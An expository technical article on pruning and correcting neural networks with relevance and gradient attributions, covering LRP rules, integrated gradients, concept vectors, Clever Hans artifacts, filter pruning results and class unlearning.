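# Pruning and correcting neural networks with relevance and gradient explanations

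## What do relevance scores, gradients and concept directions measure?

Attribution methods score how much each input feature or internal unit of a neural network contributed to a given output. Researchers developed them to explain predictions, especially those of image classifiers, and later began using the scores to change the networks. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) deleted the parts of a network that scored lowest. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) used attribution to find stray features of the training data, such as watermarks, and then made trained networks less sensitive to them. Other methods penalise unwanted explanations during training. This work overlaps with machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, classes or behaviours, and Anders and colleagues use the word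 "unlearning" for their own method. The results such edits can achieve depend partly on what the scores measure, which differs between the common methods.

### Image classifiers and Clever Hans behaviour

A convolutional image classifier is a chain of layers. The image enters as an array of pixel values. Each convolutional layer holds a number of filters, small sets of weights that slide across the layer's input, and each filter produces one map of activations (a channel). Early filters tend to respond to edges and corners, later ones to larger parts of objects. The last layer gives one number per class, the class score or logit, and the highest score determines the prediction. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write the step from one layer to the next as

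$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ a constant called the bias. The function $g$ is usually the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$.

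Training adjusts a network's weights until its scores fit the labels, and the network can rely on any feature that predicts those labels. Getting the right answer from a spurious cue is called Clever Hans behaviour, after Hans, a horse in Berlin who became a sensation in the early 1900s because he seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 it emerged that he was reading his questioner's body language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

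The best-known machine example also concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of model that summarises local image features in a "Fisher vector" and passes the result to a linear classifier. Their average precision on the class "horse" was similar, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. Heatmaps of the pixels that supported each prediction highlighted the horse and rider for the network. For the Fisher vector model, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse,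 while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

A tag on one horse picture in five cannot alone explain a precision of 80%. Many of the remaining pictures came from show-jumping events, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that hurdles and other surroundings also counted as evidence for "horse". Removing only the tag's influence would therefore have left a model that still depended heavily on context. The neural network also relied on such cues. It identified aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the images square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

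The tag and the padding are artifacts, features of the data that correlate with a label without being a valid reason for it. The Fisher vector model also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and someone has to judge whether water is a valid reason to label an image as a boat. Anders and colleagues accept that such judgements depend on expectation and expert knowledge. They distinguish more firmly between artifacts and backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in training images of several classes while replacing the true labels. A backdoor trigger is the only feature consistent with the false label, so a model learns to weight it above all other features. An artifact almost always occurs together with genuine signs of its class, so it has a weaker influence and is harder to detect.

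### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution score is the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to each input feature, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. It measures local sensitivity, such as how fast the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. It does not measure how much the pixel contributed to the current score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat beyond that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output of 1 is entirely due to $x$.

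Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar difference between gradients and relevance scores in a network that played the Atari game Breakout. The gradient was largest beside the ball, in the places where the ball's presence would have changed the network's output most. It was absent from the tunnels that the trained network dug through the wall of bricks, whereas relevance scores rose there as the tunnelling strategy developed. Several of these researchers had helped to invent the relevance method, and there was no independent record of what the network used, so the comparison can't establish which map was better. The maps still show that sensitivity and contribution can differ in a working network.

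Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the one-variable network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average gradient, one half, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

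Attributions still depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline receives zero attribution however the network uses it, so a solid black border gets none against a black baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still rests on assumptions, because each such proof fixes the class of permitted methods and the path in advance.

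### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes the class score as the relevance of the output unit and distributes it backwards through the network. LRP divides the relevance $R_j$ of each unit $j$ among the units that feed it. The relevance of a unit $i$ is the sum of the shares $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ it receives from all the units it feeds. The relevances of the pixels form a heatmap, but every intermediate unit also receives a score in the same backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

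The governing constraint is conservation, which requires that a unit pass on exactly what it received:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j .$$

If this holds everywhere, the relevances in each layer sum to the class score. In practice, some of the score can be lost. Under the basic rule, which sets each share in proportion to the contribution $z_{ij}$, the bias absorbs a fraction $b_j / z_j$ of the unit's relevance, so a bias that supplies half of a unit's input absorbs half of its relevance. The basic rule can also produce very large shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and $z_j$ is close to zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this but absorbs a little more relevance.

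Conservation does not determine the shares, and Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can meet. One family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Yeom and colleagues base their pruning on the member of this family with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Writing $(\cdot)^+$ for the positive part of a number, the rule is

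$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j .$$

This rule passes a unit's relevance back only to the units that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. Yeom and colleagues value the rule because it preserves total relevance and because its scores change less abruptly than gradients when the sample images change slightly. For a convolutional layer, they sum the relevance within each channel to get one score per filter.

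The rule gives no relevance to units with negative contributions. Suppose three units with activations 2, 1 and 1 feed a class score through weights 3, 1 and −2, with no bias. Their contributions are 6, 1 and −2, so the score is 5. The positive contributions sum to 7, so the first unit receives $5 \times 6/7 \approx 4.29$, the second $5 \times 1/7 \approx 0.71$, and the third 0. The table compares these values with those from two other LRP rules and with the score that remains after deleting each unit on its own.

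| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight, which is also the gradient of the score | 3 | 1 | −2 | |
| Contribution | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| Relevance, basic proportional rule | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| Relevance, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 8.57 | 1.43 | −5 | 5 |
| Relevance, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 4.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 5 |
| Score after deleting the unit | −1 | 4 | 7 | |

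Deleting the third unit raises the score from 5 to 7. This unit had zero relevance under the alpha-1 beta-0 rule, but removing it changes the output more than removing the second unit, which had positive relevance. Under this rule, a unit with zero relevance gave the score no support, but it may still have affected the score. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) states the usual expectation that blocking a unit of high relevance will strongly affect the prediction, and this holds for the first unit. Pruning relies on the converse, that blocking a unit of low relevance will have little effect, and this does not hold for the third unit.

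The basic proportional rule does better in this example. Its values of 6, 1 and −2 are the amounts by which the score falls when each unit is deleted, but only because a single weighted sum separates the units from the score. With more ReLU layers in between, the effect of a deletion depends on which later units it switches on or off, and no rule in the table is guaranteed to predict it. The rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their neural network, also conserves the total of 5 but gives the third unit −5. All three rules give the first two units the same signs but give the third unit different values, so the choice of rule can change which units a pruning method deletes.

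Another objection to LRP, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that it may assign different relevances to the same pixels in two networks that compute the same function with different internal weights. Plain and integrated gradients would not do this. This is a real defect when explaining a prediction to a user. It matters less when choosing internal units to delete, because the two networks have different units, and a score for units has to depend on how the network is built.

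### Concept directions

An artifact often doesn't correspond to fixed pixels or a single filter. For example, a copyright tag may appear anywhere in an image and affect many filters slightly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in one layer's activation space that represents the presence of a concept, such as stripes or a tag. The original CAV is perpendicular to a flat boundary that separates the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it.

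Kim and colleagues measure how a class score responds to the concept by projecting the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activations onto the CAV. If the three units above formed a whole layer and a concept lay exactly along the third unit, the result would be −2, meaning that a small step in the concept's direction would lower the score by about twice the step's length. The same unit had zero relevance under the alpha-1 beta-0 rule. Like the input gradient, this projection measures local sensitivity, but to a concept instead of a pixel.

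A CAV can exist for a concept that the network does not use. Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen set of images yields one. They therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random comparison images, and accept a concept only if its measured influence on the class is consistent across fits.

### Accuracy by group

It is hard to tell from ordinary accuracy whether a correction has worked, because test images usually contain the same artifact as the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) divides the images into groups by class and by whether the artifact is present, so two classes and one artifact make four groups. Average group accuracy is the mean of the groups' accuracies, and worst group accuracy is the lowest.

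Take an invented test set of 500 horses and 500 cars and a classifier that depends on the tag:

| Group | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Horses with the tag | 450 | 98% |
| Horses without the tag | 50 | 20% |
| Cars without the tag | 450 | 98% |
| Cars with the tag | 50 | 10% |

The classifier labels 897 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 89.7%. Its average group accuracy is 56.5%, and its worst group accuracy is 10%. The group accuracies reveal that the classifier depends on the tag, but computing them requires an artifact label for every test image. The groups that matter most are also the smallest, and in a group of 50, one image changes the accuracy by two percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that validation data contained too few images from these small groups to choose reliably between models or settings.

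### Where an explanation can guide an edit

Explanations can guide changes to a network's units, activations or training loss. Yeom and colleagues rank filters by relevance and permanently delete the lowest-ranked ones, along with their weights. In one version of their Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), Anders and colleagues add a layer that suppresses the part of each activation that lies along an artifact's CAV. The original weights can stay unchanged, so the earlier layers still contain whatever they learned about the artifact. Right for the right reasons (RRR) adds a penalty to the training loss for attribution on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Training can then alter any weight in the network to reduce that penalty.

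## How do relevance scores decide which filters to prune?

Yeom and colleagues designed relevance pruning mainly for transfer learning, in which researchers adapt a network trained on a large image collection to a narrower task. The collection is usually ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can do without many of the filters it learned for the other classes, and deleting them saves memory and computation. VGG-16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers that researchers still use for comparisons, has about 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion operations to classify one image.

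### The pruning procedure

The procedure is a cycle:

1. Choose reference images from the classes that the pruned network must still recognise. Ten images per class are often enough.
2. Run each image through the network and set the relevance of its true class to 1.
3. Pass this relevance back through the layers with the alpha-1 beta-0 rule.
4. Add up the relevance within each filter's channel, over all the reference images.
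5. Rank all the filters in the network in one list. Delete the lowest-ranked ones, in steps of 5% of the original number, along with their connections.
6. If there is enough data, fine-tune the network, which means training the remaining weights further on the new task.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when the network reaches a chosen size or level of accuracy.

Explanations normally start from the class score. Yeom and colleagues start from 1 instead, so that every reference image counts equally, however confident the network is about it. They recompute relevance in each pruning cycle because every deletion changes the paths through which the remaining filters affect the output.

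ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry activations past blocks of layers, need preparation before their filters are scored. Yeom and colleagues merge each batch normalisation layer, which rescales activations, into the convolution before it. This leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the relevance scores.

### The competing criteria

Yeom and colleagues compared relevance with three other scores that can be used in this cycle. Weight magnitude, $\lVert W_k \rVert$, takes the least computation. It measures the size of the weights in filter $k$ and needs no reference images, so it ranks the filters the same way whatever the network's new task is. *SInGE* (2022), which develops a pruning score from integrated gradients, notes that weight magnitude also ignores the rest of the network.

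The gradient criterion is the size of $\partial L / \partial x_k$, where $x_k$ is the filter's activation and $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Like the input gradient, it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

The first-order Taylor criterion multiplies the activation by the gradient. Deleting the filter sets $x_k$ to zero, and a straight-line approximation of the resulting change in the loss is

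$$L(x_k = 0) - L(x_k) \approx -x_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k}.$$

The criterion is the absolute value of this product. It estimates the damage that pruning is meant to avoid, but the linear approximation may not be accurate all the way from $x_k$ to zero. The gradient, Taylor and LRP criteria require about the same amount of computation.

### Comparing filters in different layers

Ranking all filters together requires scores that are comparable across layers, which weight magnitudes and gradients are not. Multiplying all the weights and biases in one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes. But the first layer's weight magnitudes become ten times larger, and the gradients with respect to its activations become ten times smaller. Relevance stays the same, because LRP divides each contribution by the total of the contributions.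 Taylor scores also stay the same, but their total can differ between layers.

Because relevance is conserved, the relevances in each layer of a simple chain of layers sum to the starting value of 1 per image, and a filter's score is its share of that total. Yeom and colleagues argue that the scores therefore don't need to be normalised separately for each layer. Without such normalisation, pruning with the other three criteria performed much worse and sometimes removed so many filters from one part of the network that the input was no longer connected to the output.

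However, equal layer totals do not make individual filter scores fully comparable. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first convolutional layer and 512 in its last, so the average filter in the first layer receives eight times as much relevance. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, attribute the high relevance in the first layers of ResNet-50 largely to the small number of filters there. This bias may be useful, since losing one filter out of 64 removes more of a layer's output than losing one out of 512. But it comes from the width of the layers and does not reflect what the filters detect. When *SAfER* (2023) separately varied how many units to delete from each layer and which ones, both choices had large effects on accuracy.

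The choice of which layers to prune also affects speed. On VGG-16, LRP and weight magnitude deleted mostly later filters, while the gradient and Taylor criteria deleted more of the early ones. Early filters process larger activation maps, so deleting them saves more computation. A VGG-16 trained on Scene 15, a set of scene photographs, needed 6.94 billion operations per image after LRP deleted 55% of its filters, and 4.66 billion after the Taylor criterion deleted the same share. Comparing the criteria at equal numbers of filters therefore gives LRP an unfair advantage if the aim is a faster network.

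### Results with fine-tuning

In their first set of experiments, Yeom and colleagues pruned AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on five datasets and fine-tuned the network after each round. The table gives some of the test accuracies in percent. The absolute accuracies are now dated, but the differences between criteria are still informative.

| Network and dataset | Filters deleted | Unpruned | Weight | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
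|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.59 | 82.07 | 82.72 | 83.00 | 83.99 |
| VGG-16, Event 8 (sports) | 55% | 95.95 | 90.19 | 90.55 | 91.79 | 93.29 |
| VGG-16, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 99.36 | 97.90 | 97.19 | 97.54 | 98.24 |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.26 | 71.84 | 70.53 | 72.11 | 74.59 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 (small images) | 30% | 91.04 | 93.36 | 93.05 | 93.29 | 93.42 |
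| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.28 | 80.17 | 78.71 | 80.26 | 85.38 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.17 | 88.27 | 86.38 | 87.55 | 94.22 |
| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.42 | 97.02 | 93.13 | 96.33 | 98.03 |

LRP had the highest accuracy in every row except two on AlexNet, where weight magnitude was slightly ahead: Cats & Dogs (95.86% against 95.81%) and CIFAR-10 (90.03% against 89.87%). On ResNet-50, LRP led the next best criterion by about five points on Scene 15 and six on Event 8. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, it led by only 0.06 points, which is too small to count as a win.

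Fine-tuning tends to narrow the differences, because the remaining filters can learn to replace deleted ones. It may also partly explain why the pruned networks beat the unpruned one on CIFAR-10, since it gave them extra training. Yeom and colleagues suggest that pruning had removed filters for ImageNet classes that CIFAR-10 lacks.

### Results without fine-tuning

LRP's advantage was much larger when Yeom and colleagues pruned without fine-tuning. They picked three ImageNet classes at random, removed the other 997 outputs, and ranked the filters with ten images per class. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Across all pruning rates, the largest gaps in accuracy between LRP and the Taylor criterion were 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50. The largest gaps between LRP and weight magnitude were 27.1, 48.3 and 30.2 points on the same three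 networks. These maximum gaps overstate the typical advantage.

In a second test, they pruned ImageNet networks to separate cats from dogs, again with ten images per class. Accuracy under LRP stayed close to 100% over a wide range of pruning rates but fell sharply under the other criteria. In one unexplained exception, 2 of the 20 repetitions on VGG-16 lost accuracy when about half the filters were gone, then recovered as pruning went on. Accuracy can therefore change abruptly even under a criterion whose scores change smoothly.

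The high pruning rates in such tests depend on the task being narrow. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and VGG-16 could lose only a few percent of their parameters before accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes dropped noticeably. Many filters with low relevance for three classes are useful for the other 997.

### How much the reference images matter

Relevance describes a filter's contribution on particular images, so the choice of images can change the ranking. Yeom and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on three artificial two-dimensional datasets, using small networks and deleting 1,000 of each network's 3,000 hidden units. When they computed relevance from one reference point per class, pruning with LRP left training accuracies of 85%, 70% and 63%, lower than pruning by weight magnitude on all three datasets. With five points per class, LRP reached 99.9%,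 99.9% and 91.9%, slightly ahead of weight magnitude and well ahead of the other two criteria.

They also drew different random sets of ten reference points per class and compared the 250 units that each criterion ranked highest with each set. The LRP selections overlapped by 93% to 94%, the gradient selections by 64% to 76%, and the Taylor selections by 46% to 51%. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues later confirmed on ResNet-18 that results stabilise at about ten images per class.

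LRP and weight magnitude preserved accuracy about equally well in these small networks, but they selected very different units to delete. The first 250 units each method selected overlapped by 0.2%, 3.3% and 9.8% on the three datasets, while two random selections of 250 from 3,000 units would overlap by 8.3% on average. The networks had so many spare units that deleting quite different sets left the same function intact. Units with low relevance scores are therefore not the only ones a network can spare, and a good result after pruning is weak evidence that the scores correctly measured each unit's contribution.

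### Tuning the rule and keeping inhibitory units

The alpha-1 beta-0 rule gives no relevance to units that only lower the class score, so these inhibitory units are among the first that pruning deletes. A filter that lowers the score for "dog" may still be kept if it raises the score for "cat", because it then receives relevance from the cat images. But a filter that lowers the score for one class without supporting any other class in the reference set receives no relevance, and deleting it can lead to false positives.

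Even when a rule assigns negative as well as positive relevance, inhibitory units are still pruned first if the ranking starts from the most negative score. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues therefore added the option of ranking by absolute relevance, which removes units near zero first and keeps those with strong effects in either direction. They also divided each network into four parts, from the early layers to the final classification layers, and searched for the best LRP rule for each part. They measured accuracy for every combination of rules at 20 pruning rates from 0% to 95%, and used the area under the resulting curve as the combination's score.

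The table shows the highest percentage of filters that could be pruned on a three-class task while keeping 95% of the original accuracy. The figures have a margin of error of about three points.

| Network | Tuned LRP | Alpha-1 beta-0 | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 26 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 28 | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 41 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
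| ResNet-50 | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |

All four networks did best with absolute relevance. For three of them, the best setting also applied the epsilon rule, which is the basic proportional rule with a small constant added to the denominator, throughout the network. On VGG-16, the choice between signed and absolute relevance affected the area under the curve more than the choice of rule in any one part of the network.

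The epsilon rule is also closely related to the Taylor criterion. Suppose that the relevance of each unit $j$ in the later layer equals its activation times the gradient of the class score $f$, so that $R_j = x_j \, \partial f / \partial x_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself. For an active ReLU unit $x_j = z_j$, so the denominator in the basic rule cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

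The same relation then holds for each earlier layer, back to the input. Apart from the small constant, the epsilon rule in a plain ReLU network equals activation times gradient, as in the Taylor criterion, but it uses the gradient of the class score instead of the loss. That difference may matter because the gradient of the usual classification loss almost vanishes for images that the network already classifies confidently, so those images hardly affect the Taylor ranking. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues did not use the Taylor criterion as a baseline, so their results do not show how much of LRP's earlier advantage came from the backward rule and how much from its starting point.

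They also extended the method to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and combines information between them using units called attention heads. On the three-class task, the area under the curve for its linear layers was 0.87 with tuned LRP, 0.77 with the original alpha-1 beta-0 rule and 0.59 with random pruning. For attention heads, the values were 0.85, 0.74 and 0.76, so the original rule did slightly worse than random pruning. The tuned method could remove 57% of one of these structures and 66% of the other while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which figure applies to which structure. The best rules for pruning the transformer produced poor heatmaps, and a combination of rules known for good heatmaps was not the best for pruning, so rules that produce convincing heatmaps may not rank internal units well.

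### Later comparisons

In more recent tests by other groups, LRP did better than weight magnitude in some settings, but the pruning procedure sometimes mattered more than the score. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, pruned ImageNet networks for two random classes, with 30 images per class and no fine-tuning. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve up to a pruning rate of 95%, averaged over five trials.

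| Network | Weight | LRP, ranked once | LRP, recomputed | LRP with accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.429 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 0.394 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.839 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.439 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.362 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.870 |

Recomputing relevance after each round helped the VGG networks but slightly hurt the ResNets. Yasui and colleagues observed that once accuracy on one class began to fall, it often collapsed, until the network predicted only the other class. They attribute this to a weakened class passing less relevance back to its filters, which makes those filters more likely to be pruned next. Relevance should not shrink this way if it starts at 1 for every image, as in the original procedure, so the explanation fits better where relevance starts from the class score.

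Their remedy is to check accuracy after each round, using the harmonic mean of the class accuracies, which drops sharply if accuracy on any class is low. When the mean falls, the method halves the number of filters to delete. If deleting even one filter lowers the mean, it tries up to ten low-ranked filters and deletes the least harmful one. On VGG-16, the same check raised the score for pruning by weight magnitude from 0.429 to 0.812, above the 0.749 that LRP scored without the check. With the check, LRP still scored higher than weight magnitude, but its lead shrank from 0.320 to 0.052.

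Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) report a less favourable result in *C-SWAP*. They ranked units once, removed them without fine-tuning, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, LRP scored 65.6, level with integrated gradients at 65.5 and far above weight magnitude at 26.0. On ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes, LRP scored 18.2, below weight magnitude at 24.0 and random pruning at 30.8.

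Shortcut connections may explain part of this failure. A shortcut adds the outputs of different layers channel by channel, so physically removing one channel requires removing the matching channels in the other layers, including any with high relevance. Setting a filter's output to zero avoids this but doesn't make the network smaller. Bauvin and colleagues argue that relevance scores do not capture these linked removals.

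Their own method, C-SWAP, works backwards from the output layer. It cuts the outgoing connections of one channel at a time, measures the change in the probability of the correct class, and deletes the channel immediately unless it gives a statistically significant benefit to at least one class. Each later measurement therefore uses the pruned network. C-SWAP scored 80.3 on ResNet-50. When they used the same measurements only to rank channels once, the score was 42.3, so much of the gain came from measuring again after each deletion. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) also found that rescoring affected the result when removing a quarter of the blocks of Mistral-7B, a language model. With a relevance score that measures effects on accuracy, removing blocks one by one and rescoring after each removal produced a different model from removing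 them all at once.

Researchers have also pruned networks for tasks other than classifying ordinary photographs. *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* (2025) prunes networks for medical images using scores such as LRP and integrated gradients. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (Shukla and Tapas, 2026) prunes networks that locate objects in a picture. Its score is a Taylor score, not LRP: activation times the gradient of the loss, summed over a whole layer. Shukla and Tapas set the weights of the lowest-scoring 5% of convolutional layers to zero, without fine-tuning, and compared the result with pruning by weight magnitude.

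The accuracy results mostly favour weight magnitude, although the abstract reports improved trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency. Weight magnitude had the higher mean average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy, on four of the five networks in the main results. On Faster R-CNN, for example, pruning by weight magnitude gave 0.155 and pruning by attribution score gave 0.148, compared with 0.152 before pruning. The attribution score did better only on RetinaNet, at 0.151 against 0.149. Pruning by attribution score made ShuffleNetV2 10% faster, while pruning by weight magnitude made it 13.7% slower. But zeroing weights doesn't change the nominal number of operations, so these timings are weak evidence of what the choice of layers saves.

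Results on language models are mixed as well. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores attention heads by masking them and measuring the effect. It compares this with Wanda, a method that scores weights by their size and the activations they receive. After 10% pruning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.5% with causal attribution and 59.5% with Wanda on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 20% pruning, Wanda did better, with 72.1% compared with 65.4% for causal attribution.

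## Can pruning remove one class or one unwanted behaviour?

Pruning for compression deletes units that matter little for any of the network's remaining tasks. Pruning to remove a single class or behaviour instead deletes units that matter a lot for the unwanted output and little for everything else. Finding these units usually takes two sets of reference examples, one that triggers the unwanted output and one that represents the network's other tasks.

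### The differential score

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, define a differential score for this purpose. They average the relevance of each unit $k$ over the two sets and subtract one average from the other:

$$\bar R_k^{\text{diff}} = \bar R_k^{\text{general}} - \bar R_k^{\text{undesired}}.$$

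They then delete the units with the lowest values. In the invented example below, the relevances for each set of examples sum to 1.

| Unit | General relevance | Unwanted relevance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the unwanted class | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Shared | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Idle | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| General | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Compression uses only the general examples and would delete the idle unit first. Ranking by unwanted relevance alone would start with the shared unit, which carries 40% of the relevance for the other outputs. The differential score selects the class-specific unit.

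The shared unit is second in line for deletion, ahead of the idle one. A unit with relevances of 0 and 0.10 would also score −0.10, although deleting it should barely affect the other outputs. Subtraction therefore protects shared units only while the number of deletions is small. But stopping after the first deletion leaves units that carried 65% of the relevance for the unwanted class.

*CLUE* (2025), a method for unlearning in language models, keeps the two sets separate instead of subtracting. It extracts one circuit, or subnetwork, that produces the harmful responses and another that produces the responses to be kept. It also determines whether connected units form an AND gate or an OR gate, which a separate score for each unit cannot show. At an OR gate, either input is enough, so cutting only one leaves the behaviour in place.

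### Removing a class from an image classifier

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, used LRP to make image classifiers lose one class without any retraining. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a few dozen images of the class from outside the training set. They used 36 images of the digit 1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 33 images for one ImageNet class.
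2. For each image, compute the relevance of every neuron in one fully connected layer near the output, and list the $N$ neurons with the highest relevance.
3. Count how many of these lists each neuron appears in.
4. Set all incoming weights of the most frequent neurons to zero.

This ranking uses relevance for the forgotten class only, so it does not protect neurons that other classes also use. Chang and colleagues expect the network to still recognise the other classes because it has redundant paths for them and the edit changes only one layer. They do not edit the output layer because they think doing so would only suppress the network's output for the forgotten class.

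The table gives accuracies in percent and approximate shares of neurons. Networks retrained without the class scored 0% on it, and the last column gives their accuracy on the other classes.

| Dataset and network | Neurons zeroed in the layer | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after | Other classes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
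| MNIST, ALLCNN | 20% | 99 | 0 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 25% | 99 | 3 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 10% | 96 | 1 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| mini-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 10% | 88 | 0 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

On these measures the edit matches retraining, and it is much faster. On CIFAR-10 it took 14 seconds, compared with 484 for retraining.

Accuracy on the target class may barely change until enough neurons are pruned. On MNIST, zeroing 4% of the neurons left accuracy on the digit 1 at 99%, but it fell to 64% at 8%, 13% at 12%, and 0.5% at 16%. Chang and colleagues explain the delay by redundancy, with the remaining neurons compensating until too few are left. Pruning too many neurons also lowers accuracy on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, it fell to between 93% and 97%, depending on the settings, when 30% of the neurons were zeroed.

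The four LRP rules tested gave almost the same results. With 16% of the MNIST neurons zeroed, accuracy on the forgotten digit was between 0.1% and 0.7% under all of them. This is because, in a layer that feeds the class score directly, these rules rank the positive contributions in the same order, and the method uses only the top of that ranking. Other attribution methods gave different results. With PatternAttribution, which is based on patterns that the network has learned to respond to, accuracy on the digit was still 83% after 20% of the neurons were zeroed.

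List length also mattered. With 12% of the neurons zeroed on MNIST, lists of 50 neurons reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 13%, while lists of 100 left it at 89%. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer lists include less relevant neurons. The counting step makes this worse because it gives the hundredth neuron on a list as much weight as the first.

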